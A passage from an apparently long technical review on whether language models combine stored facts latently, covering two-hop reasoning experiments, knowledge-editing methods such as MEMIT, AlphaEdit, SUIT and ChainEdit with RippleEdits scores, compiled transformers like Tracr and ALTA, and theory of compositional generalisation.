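They conclude that a model must see a person in two-hop text before it can reason about them this way. Venuto and Venuto found an exception with the standard architecture. They kept isolated facts out of the two-hop examples but stated each individual fact a second time in a different format. In that format, a placeholder token moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. After long training, their model could combine the isolated facts too.

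They then removed parts of this treatment one at a time.

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, the model still couldn't combine them.
- When all the chained facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in it, the model succeeded partially on a small graph of 200 entities and failed on the full-sized one.
- When the training data had no two-hop examples, the model failed on chained facts as well.

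The placeholder changes a fact's position in the sequence, but it doesn't force the model to retrieve that fact in a higher layer, because Ben's name is available from the first layer. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format leads the model to process isolated facts the same way as chained ones, which would explain why the chained facts also had to appear in that format.

Venuto and Venuto also tried identity statements, which teach the model to map each bridge entity to itself. Lin and others, who proposed the method, had found that it let a model answer two-hop questions without any two-hop examples, by encouraging a direct shortcut from the first entity to the answer. The method failed in Venuto and Venuto's more complex setting.

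### Passing the bridge on as a name

Sharing weights doesn't always work. Zhang and colleagues trained their looped model on 7.2 two-hop examples per chained fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used only two per fact in their main experiments, and their plain looped transformer correctly answered no more than 1.2% of questions about isolated facts. With four examples per fact, it still didn't generalise to isolated facts.

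Zhang and Chen attribute this to the form in which the bridge entity reaches the second pass. The model learned its facts about Ben from sentences that contain his token, but a plain loop passes him on as a hidden state. Their Baton models convert that hidden state, h, back into a token embedding between the two passes:

φ(h) = Σᵥ q(v | h) Wᵥ

Here q(v | h) is the probability the model gives to token v, and Wᵥ is that token's embedding. If the model gives Ben a probability close to 1, the result is almost exactly Ben's embedding, and the second pass can process the question like an ordinary one about him.

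When the researchers trained the models to predict only the answer, two of the three Baton versions answered nearly every question about isolated facts. To check that the embedding mattered, they passed on the hidden state instead in one of these versions, rescaled to a similar length. Accuracy fell to 2%, although the first pass still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions.

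The results changed when the models were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are. In "Ana's child's child is Cleo", another relation follows "Ana's child's". The simplest Baton version takes the bridge entity from the hidden state at that point, but next-token training trains the same state to predict a relation. Its accuracy on isolated facts was 0%. Another version, Baton-Q₀, takes the bridge entity from a separate stream of vectors that has no prediction target of its own. Its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and had fallen to 49% by the end of training.

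During the decline, the models still answered every question about the isolated facts correctly, and the first pass still found the right bridge entity for most two-hop questions. Inserting the correct embedding by hand raised final accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second step had therefore deteriorated, even though the models could still recall the fact that step required.

Zhang and Chen partly traced the cause. They replaced the training targets at unpredictable points with idealised probabilities, to remove the effects of which sentences the training set included. Accuracy still declined, but it stayed at 99% to 100% when they also removed every target except the answer from the two-hop sentences. They don't know how the removed targets damage the second step. They also leave open whether this happens in large language models, since they tested only small models trained on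 a single sentence format.

### Two steps or a direct answer

A correct answer doesn't show that a model used the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for that entity inside pretrained models performing 18 two-step tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author. The prompt contained ten worked examples, but the model had to supply the facts itself.

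Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters visibly took the two-step route when asked for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym. The English antonym became prominent in the middle layers, followed by the Spanish word. When the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate item was either very weak or strong, rather than in between.

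The route had little to do with the model's accuracy. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate signal explained only 22% of the variation. The signal was much more closely related to the geometry of the embeddings. For each task, the researchers fitted a translation from the input's embedding to the answer's output vector. The better this translation worked, the weaker the intermediate signal was (r² = 0.65). This resembles geometric memory, in which the positions of vectors can replace a chain of lookups.

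The correlation comes from only 12 tasks, because the other six had too few correct answers to analyse. The model may also have represented the director even when decoding failed to detect him, although a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results. Where the route really is direct, the model has in effect learned a third relation, from films to years, and doesn't combine the other two to answer.

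### Two-hop questions for large language models

When a model trained on web text answers a two-step question correctly, it is hard to rule out that it did so without combining the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without working out her birth year, because it has often seen that country mentioned with her or because the country is a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

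Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts in a single pass, but they did well when they could write out the intermediate step. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew in a single pass. This success fits the account based on layers if the familiar fact comes second, because pretraining may have stored that fact in the upper layers as well.

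Newer models do better with facts from pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) required models to answer immediately when asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Greenblatt chose questions whose parts were unlikely to appear together in text, and for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

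| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 after the question. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. Neither method adds layers, so the maximum number of sequential steps before the answer stays the same. But the extra tokens allow more computation in parallel, which might let the model attempt the same lookup several times. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

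Progress hasn't been steady, since Opus 4 outperformed the later Opus 4.5. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and marked any response with visible reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered its scores, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it. More recent models could well score higher.

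A second set of questions compares parallel lookups with sequential ones. Asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%. A model can recall both numbers in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The small transformers that Wang and colleagues trained also did better on parallel lookups, perhaps for the same reason.

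Khandelwal and Pavlick compared models that answer at once with models that reason in writing first. They used 100 questions from each of four tasks and measured how often a model failed the combined question after answering each of its steps correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the time, and its reasoning model, o4-mini, failed 18% of the time. For DeepSeek, the failure rate was 41% without written reasoning and 31% with it. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, so written reasoning might not account for the whole improvement. Among Llama 3 models, the rate fell from 72% for the smallest to 39% for the largest, but it didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

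### Two facts given in the prompt

If both facts are in the prompt, the model shouldn't need to have stored either one in the right layer, because attention in every layer can reach the tokens that state them. The model still has to take the steps in order, and it must have learned how to do so.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The prompt listed three people's birth years, followed by statements that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. The whole text was seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

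No model reliably did better than guessing, with the partial exception of the transformers with 8 billion parameters, which reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The models could read the prompt, since those trained on 1 trillion tokens found the answer at least 99% of the time when a similar prompt stated it directly and contained no unrelated text.

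Opus 4.5 can follow longer chains when the prompt includes a lookup table for each step. When Greenblatt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. He describes this as a simple matching task that requires no stored knowledge.

Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee success when the facts are in the prompt, either. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models of 2024, thousands of facts and asked them to compare entities whose values the text didn't state. The models had to find two other entities that connected them. The best score was 37.3%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and came from Gemini answering directly with a retrieval system. When Gemini wrote out its reasoning, it scored 12.0%, often concluding that the facts didn't determine the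 answer. A small transformer trained on the same facts for a very long time scored 99.3% using knowledge in its weights.

Allen-Zhu tested base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason, and recommends including simple two-hop examples in pretraining text from early on. Opus 4.5 was also trained after pretraining, so its better results could come from that later training, its scale or two-hop examples in its training data.

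## When one fact is edited, do its logical consequences follow?

Changing one fact can show whether a model combines two facts to answer a two-hop question, which a correct answer alone doesn't show. Suppose a model has learned that Ana is Ben's parent and Ben is Cleo's parent, and researchers edit its weights so that it names Fay as Ben's parent instead. If the model finds Cleo's grandparent by way of Ben, it will now name Fay as Cleo's grandparent too.

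Knowledge editing therefore tests the third sense of survival. A plain list of facts can be deductively closed if it happens to include every consequence, but changing one entry breaks that closure. In a connected theory, the consequences would change too.

### What should change when Ben has a different parent

The edit replaces "Ben is a child of Ana" with "Ben is a child of Fay".

| Statement | After the edit | Reason |
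|---|---|---|
| Ana is a parent of Ben | False | Inverse of the old fact |
| Fay is a parent of Ben | True | Inverse of the new fact |
| Fay is a grandparent of Cleo | True | Ben is still Cleo's parent |
| Ben is a parent of Cleo | Still true | Doesn't depend on Ben's own parent |
| Ana is a grandparent of Cleo | Unsupported | Could still hold through Cleo's other parent |
| Dara is Ben's sibling | Undetermined | Depends on what else changes |

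For the last row, suppose the model also stores the claims that Dara is Ben's sibling, that Dara's parent is Ana, and that siblings have the same parent. Once Fay is Ben's parent, these three claims can't all be true. Making Fay Dara's parent too, dropping the claim that Dara is Ben's sibling, or allowing for half-siblings would each restore consistency, and logic doesn't determine which to choose.

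Philosophers study this choice as belief revision, and Hase and colleagues have raised it as a problem for model editing. The right revision depends on why Ben's parent changed, and the edit doesn't include that reason. If someone corrected a mistake in the family's records, Dara's entry may be wrong too, but if Fay adopted only Ben, Dara's parent is still Ana.

*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an edit makes two people siblings and a rule requires siblings to have the same father. Either person's father could become the father of both, depending on which family adopted the other's child. The system can record both options and let the user choose. A test that accepts only one option would count the other as an error, so the clearest evidence comes from consequences like those in the first three rows of the table.

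### Rewriting one entry in a feed-forward layer

Many editing methods use a "locate-then-edit" approach. They treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table and rewrite part of its second matrix, B. The edit to Ben's parent works as follows.

1. The researchers run the model on "Ben" after various opening phrases and average the vectors that B receives at the last token of the name. This average is the key, k.
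2. They search for a vector that makes the model complete "Ben's parent is" with "Fay" when they add it to Ben's hidden state. Penalties keep this vector small and discourage changes to how the model continues "Ben is a". From the result, they calculate r, the change needed in B's output.
3. They compute a change Δ to the matrix so that Δk is close to r.

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, set out how one such method, AlphaEdit, carries out the last step. It chooses the Δ that minimises

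|ΔPK − R|² + |ΔPKₚ|² + |ΔP|²

and adds ΔP to B. The columns of K are the keys of the facts to edit, and those of R are the changes needed in their outputs. Kₚ holds the keys from earlier edits. P is a matrix that removes directions used by a large sample of the model's existing keys, so that the edit has little effect on them. The first term therefore inserts the new facts, the second protects earlier edits, and the third keeps the change small. No term refers to facts that follow from the edit.

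The solution is simple for a single first edit. If P removes nothing, it is the outer product

Δ = (r ⊗ k) / (1 + k · k)

For another key k′, the output changes by r (k · k′) / (1 + k · k), so the edit has more effect on keys that are more similar to k. Suppose Ben's key is (0.8, 0.6, 0), Cleo's is (0.28, 0.96, 0) and Fay's is (0, 0, 1). Cleo's key has a dot product of 0.8 with Ben's, so her lookup changes 80% as much as his. That could push the model towards wrongly naming Fay as Cleo's parent. Fay's key has a dot product of 0 with Ben's, so her lookup doesn't change, although the model should now name Ben as her child.

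AlphaEdit's P would reduce the damage to Cleo's facts if her key were in the protected sample. But it would also keep her lookup from changing, so if the lookup held a separate entry for her grandparent, that entry would stay the same when it should change.

Editing the fact about Ben's parent can still change the model's answer about Cleo's grandparent if the model looks up Ben's parent on the way to that answer. But the lookup may happen too late to use the edit. Park and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B, counting from zero, and the model may identify Ben as Cleo's parent only after those layers have run. If a later layer has its own copy of the old fact that Ana is Ben's parent, the model could still answer "Ana".

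### Scores on RippleEdits

The RippleEdits benchmark (Cohen et al., 2024) tests whether related facts change and unrelated ones stay the same after an edit. Park and colleagues used it to compare three methods, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT is an earlier method that can edit many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds the protection of P. SUIT also removes from the key what many subjects share, and restricts the change in the hidden state to two directions linked to the old and new answers.

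| Criterion | Example after the edit to Ben | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Fay's child is Ben | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Compositionality I | Ben's parent lives where Fay lives | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Compositionality II | The parent of Cleo's parent is Fay | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | Benny, as Ben is also known, is Fay's child | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
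| Preservation | Ben's other parent stays the same | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Ben's job stays the same | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

The edited fact is the first step in Compositionality I and the second in Compositionality II. All three methods scored zero on Compositionality II. This could be because the model performs the second step too late to use the edit, but the identical scores could also mean that the sample contained few usable questions of this kind.

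A general failure to insert new facts doesn't explain the low scores for logical generalisation. In a separate test of 1,000 edits to Llama 3, SUIT produced the new answer 99.7% of the time, and 90.3% when the researchers reworded the prompt. It also kept 74.2% of the neighbouring facts they checked, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Despite this greater precision, SUIT's lead in logical generalisation was only 4.7 percentage points on 100 edits, which could be due to chance.

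Dong and colleagues found similar scores with other methods. They tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B with MEMIT, an improved version of MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA, which trains small additional matrices. Logical generalisation scores ranged from 16.5% to 23.7% across the eight combinations of model and method, so the problem isn't specific to least-squares updates. The two studies disagree on other criteria, such as subject aliasing, for which Dong and colleagues measured 75.7% with MEMIT on Llama 3. Their set-ups must differ, which makes their agreement on logical generalisation more informative.

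Neither study reports how many of these questions the models answered correctly before the edit, so a score of about 20% doesn't show that a fifth of the consequences depended on the edited fact.

A model could also fail because it lacks another fact that the inference requires. To check this, Dong and colleagues kept only the questions for which Llama 3 already knew the additional fact. Llama 3 still scored only 19.5% with the improved version of MEMIT. When they instead put the additional fact in the prompt, the score rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. Doing the same for two-hop questions raised accuracy from 33.2% to 68.4%. Missing knowledge therefore explains many of the two-hop failures, but not most of the failures of logical generalisation.

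### Writing in the consequences by rule

ChainEdit works out the consequences outside the model's weights and adds them as further edits. To find rules for this, Dong and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for chains of relations that often link the same two items as a single relation. For example, the chain from a person to their birthplace and then to its country often leads to the person's nationality. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules. The researchers asked a language model whether each rule generally holds, then made the final selection by hand.

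Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. The system applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, so it queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the output is "Mary", the system adds "Alice's mother is Mary" to the set of edits. The editing method then writes both facts into the weights.

In Llama 3, this raised logical generalisation by 40 to 46 percentage points, to between 58.7% and 65.7%. Accuracy on two-hop questions rose by only 3 to 14 points. If the edits had made the model better at reasoning from new facts in general, we might expect a larger improvement on two-hop questions.

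The model supplies the intermediate answers in this process, such as the name of Carol's spouse. Its judgement of the rules mattered less. In Qwen, rules taken from Wikidata without a language model's approval raised the improved MEMIT's score from 22.3% to 53.0%. Having a language model approve the rules raised it to 60.0%, and selecting them manually raised it to 61.5%. For the other three methods, the language model's approval added less than 2 points.

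### Editing a neighbourhood of facts together

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, also supply the consequences, but they choose the new outputs for all the facts together. For each edit, they use ChainEdit's procedure to list facts that should change, and add a second list of facts that should stay the same. They then choose an output vᵢ for each fact to be changed, including the original edit, by minimising

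Σᵢ −log P(new answer i | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) |vᵢ − Bkᵢ|² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ|²

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each fact's output close to its old value, with a penalty that grows with dᵢ, the similarity between that fact's key and the closest key among the facts to preserve. The third keeps the outputs for similar keys close together, because sᵢⱼ is larger when keys i and j are closer. The constants α and β set the strength of these penalties.

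The reason for the third term is that one matrix has to produce all the outputs. If B + Δ turns kᵢ into vᵢ and kⱼ into vⱼ, then

vᵢ − vⱼ = (B + Δ)(kᵢ − kⱼ)

A matrix can therefore produce very different outputs for nearly identical keys only if it has a very large effect in some direction. This limit applies whether or not the facts are logically related. The objective includes entailed facts only because the rules add them to the list.

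The method also rejects an edit if the new fact, or more than one of its listed consequences, remains too unlikely under the planned outputs. In Llama 3, it rejected 31 of 839 edits. The scores below include the rejected edits.

| Method, on Llama 3 8B | Facts supplied to the editor | Logical generalisation | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | The new fact | 18.6% | Dong and colleagues |
| MEMIT | The new fact and its consequences | 58.7% | Dong and colleagues |
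| MEMIT | The neighbourhood | 58.3% | Huang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | The neighbourhood | 60.5% | Huang and colleagues |
| Joint optimisation, no rejections | The neighbourhood | 66.4% | Huang and colleagues |
| Joint optimisation | The neighbourhood | 72.1% | Huang and colleagues |

The comparison between studies is approximate because Dong and colleagues reversed each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate. Even so, giving the editor the consequences accounts for most of the improvement over MEMIT's original score. Joint optimisation adds a smaller amount, but has a clearer advantage in protecting other facts, with a relation specificity of 72.4% compared with 55.7% for AlphaEdit.

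### Did the model or the editor supply the dependency?

These gains mostly show that an editor can write more facts into a model. A model that receives "Ben's parent is Fay" and "Cleo's grandparent is Fay" as separate edits can answer questions about both facts without representing any connection between them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee correct answers about unlisted consequences, since two edited models can match on every listed fact and still differ on another.

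Replacing 30% of the listed facts with facts from other edits reduced logical generalisation only from 72.1% to 64.8%. If every correct answer needed its own entry, and unlisted consequences scored about 19%, the score would have fallen to about 56% (0.7 × 72.1 + 0.3 × 19). Some consequences may therefore have followed from other edits, although several entries on a list could also have supported the same answer.

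In the other experiment, they gave five editing methods only the new fact and tested GPT-J on the facts they expected to change. The model gave the expected answer 58% to 68% of the time, far more often than the RippleEdits scores would suggest, but this measure also counted answers that were already correct before the edit. The edits also spread to facts that should have stayed the same. On average, the model answered 65% of these correctly before the edit and wrongly afterwards. An edit that pushes many answers towards "Fay" will get some consequences right by accident.

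For most methods, related facts were also more likely to change as expected when training on them and on the original fact would adjust the weights in similar directions. Facts that should have stayed the same were more likely to change when their keys were close to the edited one. These are correlations, but they fit the formula for a single edit, in which the overlap between keys determines how far the change spreads.

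A second edit would give a clearer answer. After ChainEdit has made Fay both Ben's parent and Cleo's grandparent, researchers could use a plain editor to change only Ben's parent to Gus. If the model then named Gus as Cleo's grandparent, the two facts would be connected inside it. If it still named Fay, ChainEdit would have added a separate entry that the second edit left out of date.

Editing a single layer can also change logically related facts if the model has the right structure. In small transformers that had learned bilinear relations from invented families, giving a woman a new husband usually gave her children a new father too, although only the marriage was edited. The low scores for Llama and Qwen therefore can't be explained only by the edits being local.

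## Does preserved structure produce systematic generalisation?

An edited model may fail to update the consequences of a fact because no setting of its weights can express the general rule, or because training didn't find a setting that does. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by setting a transformer's weights directly instead of training it.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language that Weiss and others designed so that each instruction matches something a transformer can do. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each token separately, as a feed-forward step does. A select-aggregate instruction selects certain tokens and averages their values, as attention does.

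One example computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Compiling it takes six steps.

1. Tracr draws the program as a graph with two operations. One marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and the other averages those marks over all the tokens so far.
2. It lists every value that each operation could produce.
3. It turns the marking operation into a feed-forward step and the averaging operation into an attention head.
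4. It assigns both to layers, with the marking first because the averaging depends on it.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the hidden state, at right angles to all the others.
6. It fills in the weight matrices.

For the input "x a c x", the feed-forward step writes 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the attention head computes the running averages 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The hidden state has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold one variable each.

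*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops by letting every layer use the same weights. One of its programs computes parity, which is whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of 1s. At the start, each token's value is its own digit, and only the first token's value is final. In every layer, the program checks the left neighbour of each token whose value isn't final. If the neighbour's value is final, the program sets the token's value to 1 if the two values differ or 0 if they match, and marks it as final.

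| Stage | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 (final) | 0 | 1 |
| After one layer | 1 (final) | 1 (final) | 1 |
| After two layers | 1 (final) | 1 (final) | 0 (final) |

The last token's 0 means that the number of 1s is even. A longer string needs more layers, but no new rules.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compiled production systems, a classic form of symbolic program, into a transformer. Each production pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition holds. Attention tests the condition by matching queries with keys, and the retrieved values carry out the action. From one worked example, a compiled network can infer a pattern such as "x was V by y" becoming "V (y, x)" and apply it to new phrases, even meaningless ones.

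They prove that their programming language is Turing universal, so it can express any computation a computer can perform. Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a Classical system, and this result shows one way to do so. However, the proof applies to a modified transformer with all-or-nothing attention and no feed-forward steps. They also stress that their work is about "computability, and not learnability".

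### The same tasks learned from examples

To find out whether training discovers such programs, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on parity strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. Some of the models had shared weights and enough layers to learn the step-by-step program, but all the models behaved like a different program, which counts the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether that count is even or odd. They could handle some longer strings, but not strings with more 1s than any training example.

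The researchers explain such failures by asking which parts of a program the training data tests. They call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change its output on some training example. If a program isn't minimal, some of the weights that implement it can change without affecting any training prediction. The counting program needs separate rules for different counts, and no training string contains 25 ones, so the training data doesn't test the rule for 25. The step-by-step program uses all its rules even on short strings, provided it identifies the neighbouring token by relative position.

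They tested this explanation by training the feed-forward weights to reproduce a program's intermediate values and compiling the other weights. The models trained on the step-by-step program with relative positions generalised to longer strings. Models could therefore learn the general rule from the same strings, but only when the training signal specified the steps. Models trained on answers alone behaved like the counting program, even though its minimal version has 31 rules and the step-by-step program has seven. The counting program needs fewer layers, however, which may make it easier to learn.

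*Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) tried to give an existing language model a compiled program. GPT-2-large was fine-tuned both to solve a task and to encode the program's variables in its hidden states. Adding noise to the part of the hidden state that held these variables harmed accuracy much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model was using them. The table compares how this method and ordinary fine-tuning perform on unfamiliar inputs.

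| Test | With the program's variables | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting letters, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The method helped on the bracket task but not on the other two. So a model can contain the right variables and use them on familiar inputs without running the program on unfamiliar ones.

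### SCAN and meta-learning

Lake and Baroni's SCAN tasks, introduced in 2018, are a well-known test of systematic generalisation. A network must translate commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. The hardest versions test networks on longer sequences than they saw in training, or on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts.

Shaw and colleagues wrote an ALTA program that solves every SCAN example by building a tree of the command's grammar and working through it. When they kept only the rules that the training examples use, the program still scored 100% on the hardest tests, so the training examples cover all the rules it needs. But transformers trained on the same examples all generalised poorly, and adding layers didn't help, even with up to 256 each in the encoder and decoder.

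Methods that did well on SCAN generally broke the commands into symbolic parts in some way. Lake and Baroni (2023) instead changed the training, using meta-learning. They trained a network on many small tasks in which the meanings of words changed from task to task, so each time it had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then combine them.

SCAN is still useful for studying networks trained from scratch, because researchers control what the training set leaves out. It is weaker evidence about current language models, because its examples have been public for years and may be in their training text. Much of the later work uses invented symbols or generated data, so researchers can check exactly which combinations are new.

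### Why generalisation can require separate parts

If a model does handle new combinations, its vectors may have to take a particular form. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result of this kind. In their setting, an image has k features with two possible values each, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). A fixed encoder turns the image into a vector, and gradient descent trains a linear classifier for each feature on some of the combinations. They set three requirements:

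- The classifiers can in principle give every combination of answers.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted set of examples are right about all combinations, including those they never saw.
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities.

The proof covers two definitions of the permitted sets. The first allows any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second allows any set made up of one combination and k others that each differ from it in one feature.

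Under these conditions, each image's vector must be a sum with one part for each feature:

z = u(shape) + u(colour) + …

The change from square to circle must also be at right angles to the change from red to blue. The argument runs as follows.

1. Gradient descent moves each classifier towards the boundary that leaves the widest possible margin between the two classes.
2. Because the probabilities must stay the same whichever permitted set is used, every training example has to lie exactly on the edge of that margin.
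3. Changing the colour therefore can't affect the shape score, and changing the shape always shifts the vector by the same amount.
4. The shape classifier's weights point in the direction of that shift. Since a change of colour doesn't affect the score, it must be at right angles to the shift.

A small example shows why the right angle matters. Suppose we train a shape classifier on a red square, a red circle and a blue circle, then test it on a blue square. Negative scores mean "square" and positive scores mean "circle".

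| Image | Slanted code | Shape score | Right-angled code | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Blue circle | (1.5, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Blue square (withheld) | (0.5, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | −1 |

Both codes are sums of a shape part and a colour part, but in the slanted code, changing red to blue also moves the vector towards the circles. This puts the blue square exactly on the boundary. If the training set had included the blue square instead of the blue circle, the classifier would have got all four combinations right. The slanted code therefore generalises from some training sets but not others, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

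Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse in this setting, that additive vectors with right angles between features are enough for this kind of generalisation. They looked for the predicted structure in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and in DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of one vector per feature value explained about 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Changes in different features had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 0 is a right angle, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose vectors were closer to such sums also did better on combinations their classifiers hadn't seen.

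These results show a partial match and a correlation, so they don't establish that the structure causes the generalisation. The theorem also requires a model to succeed with every permitted training set, while a real encoder learns from only one dataset. It also covers only the recognition of separate features. A sum of feature vectors can show that a picture contains a cat and a person without recording which is on top of the other, just as adding the vectors for Ana and Ben doesn't show who is the parent.

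### What a network can miss even with the right parts

Well-separated parts aren't enough for relations, which depend on how items go together. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which have a fixed representation and learn only a linear readout from it. Such models approximate very wide neural networks whose internal features hardly change during training. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

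They prove that these models can only add up values for the components, and combinations of components, that occurred in training. For a pair (a, b) from the training set, the output is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term lets the model memorise any answer for that pair. For a new pair, that term is missing, so the model has to rely on f₁(a) + f₂(b).

This is enough for an ordering such as "older than", because f₁ can return a person's rank and f₂ its negative. But it fails for equivalence relations, such as "belongs to the same family as". Suppose Ana and Cleo belong to one family, Fay and Hal belong to another, and the model has to judge four new pairs, with a positive output meaning "same family".

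| New pair | Output | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Cleo | f₁(Ana) + f₂(Cleo) | Positive |
| Fay, Hal | f₁(Fay) + f₂(Hal) | Positive |
| Ana, Hal | f₁(Ana) + f₂(Hal) | Negative |
| Fay, Cleo | f₁(Fay) + f₂(Cleo) | Negative |

The two outputs that should be positive have the same sum as the two that should be negative, so they can't all have the correct sign. The model fails even though every person has a clear vector and the model can learn all the training pairs.

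This doesn't contradict the converse that Uselis and colleagues proved, because their classifiers identify one feature at a time, whereas "same family" depends on whether two people match. A network that can change its representations during training might avoid the problem, for example by moving members of one family close together.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also identify two ways to fail on tasks that addition can solve. They call one of them memorisation leak. In their example, a model learns to add the hidden values of two symbols. If its representation encodes particular pairs as well as single symbols, training assigns part of each answer to the pair. That part is missing for new pairs, so the model's answers are too small by a factor of

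m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that appear with every possible partner in training, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes single symbols. When the representation doesn't encode pairs at all, S is 1/2 and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, so the model gives about 2.7 for 3 + 1. With p = 3, it gives about 3.4.

They call the other failure shortcut bias. In one task, a context symbol determines which of two features matters. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many models relied on this cue, memorised the exceptions, and got every combination withheld from training wrong.

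Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers showed both problems on similar tasks that the researchers built from images. Those tests used only tasks that addition can solve, so they don't show that deep networks have the same difficulty with equivalence relations. The researchers haven't tested the theory on large language models.

### When training separates the parts

The necessity theorem and the kernel theory start from a fixed representation. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) examines when training produces a representation with separate parts. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 80% to Ana and 20% to Fay being Ben's parent, and 60% to Lima and 40% to Oslo being his home town. If parent and home town are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 48%, 32%, 12% and 8%. These are the entries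 of the outer product of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). The model could store all four probabilities or just the two shorter lists, which take less space and contain the same information.

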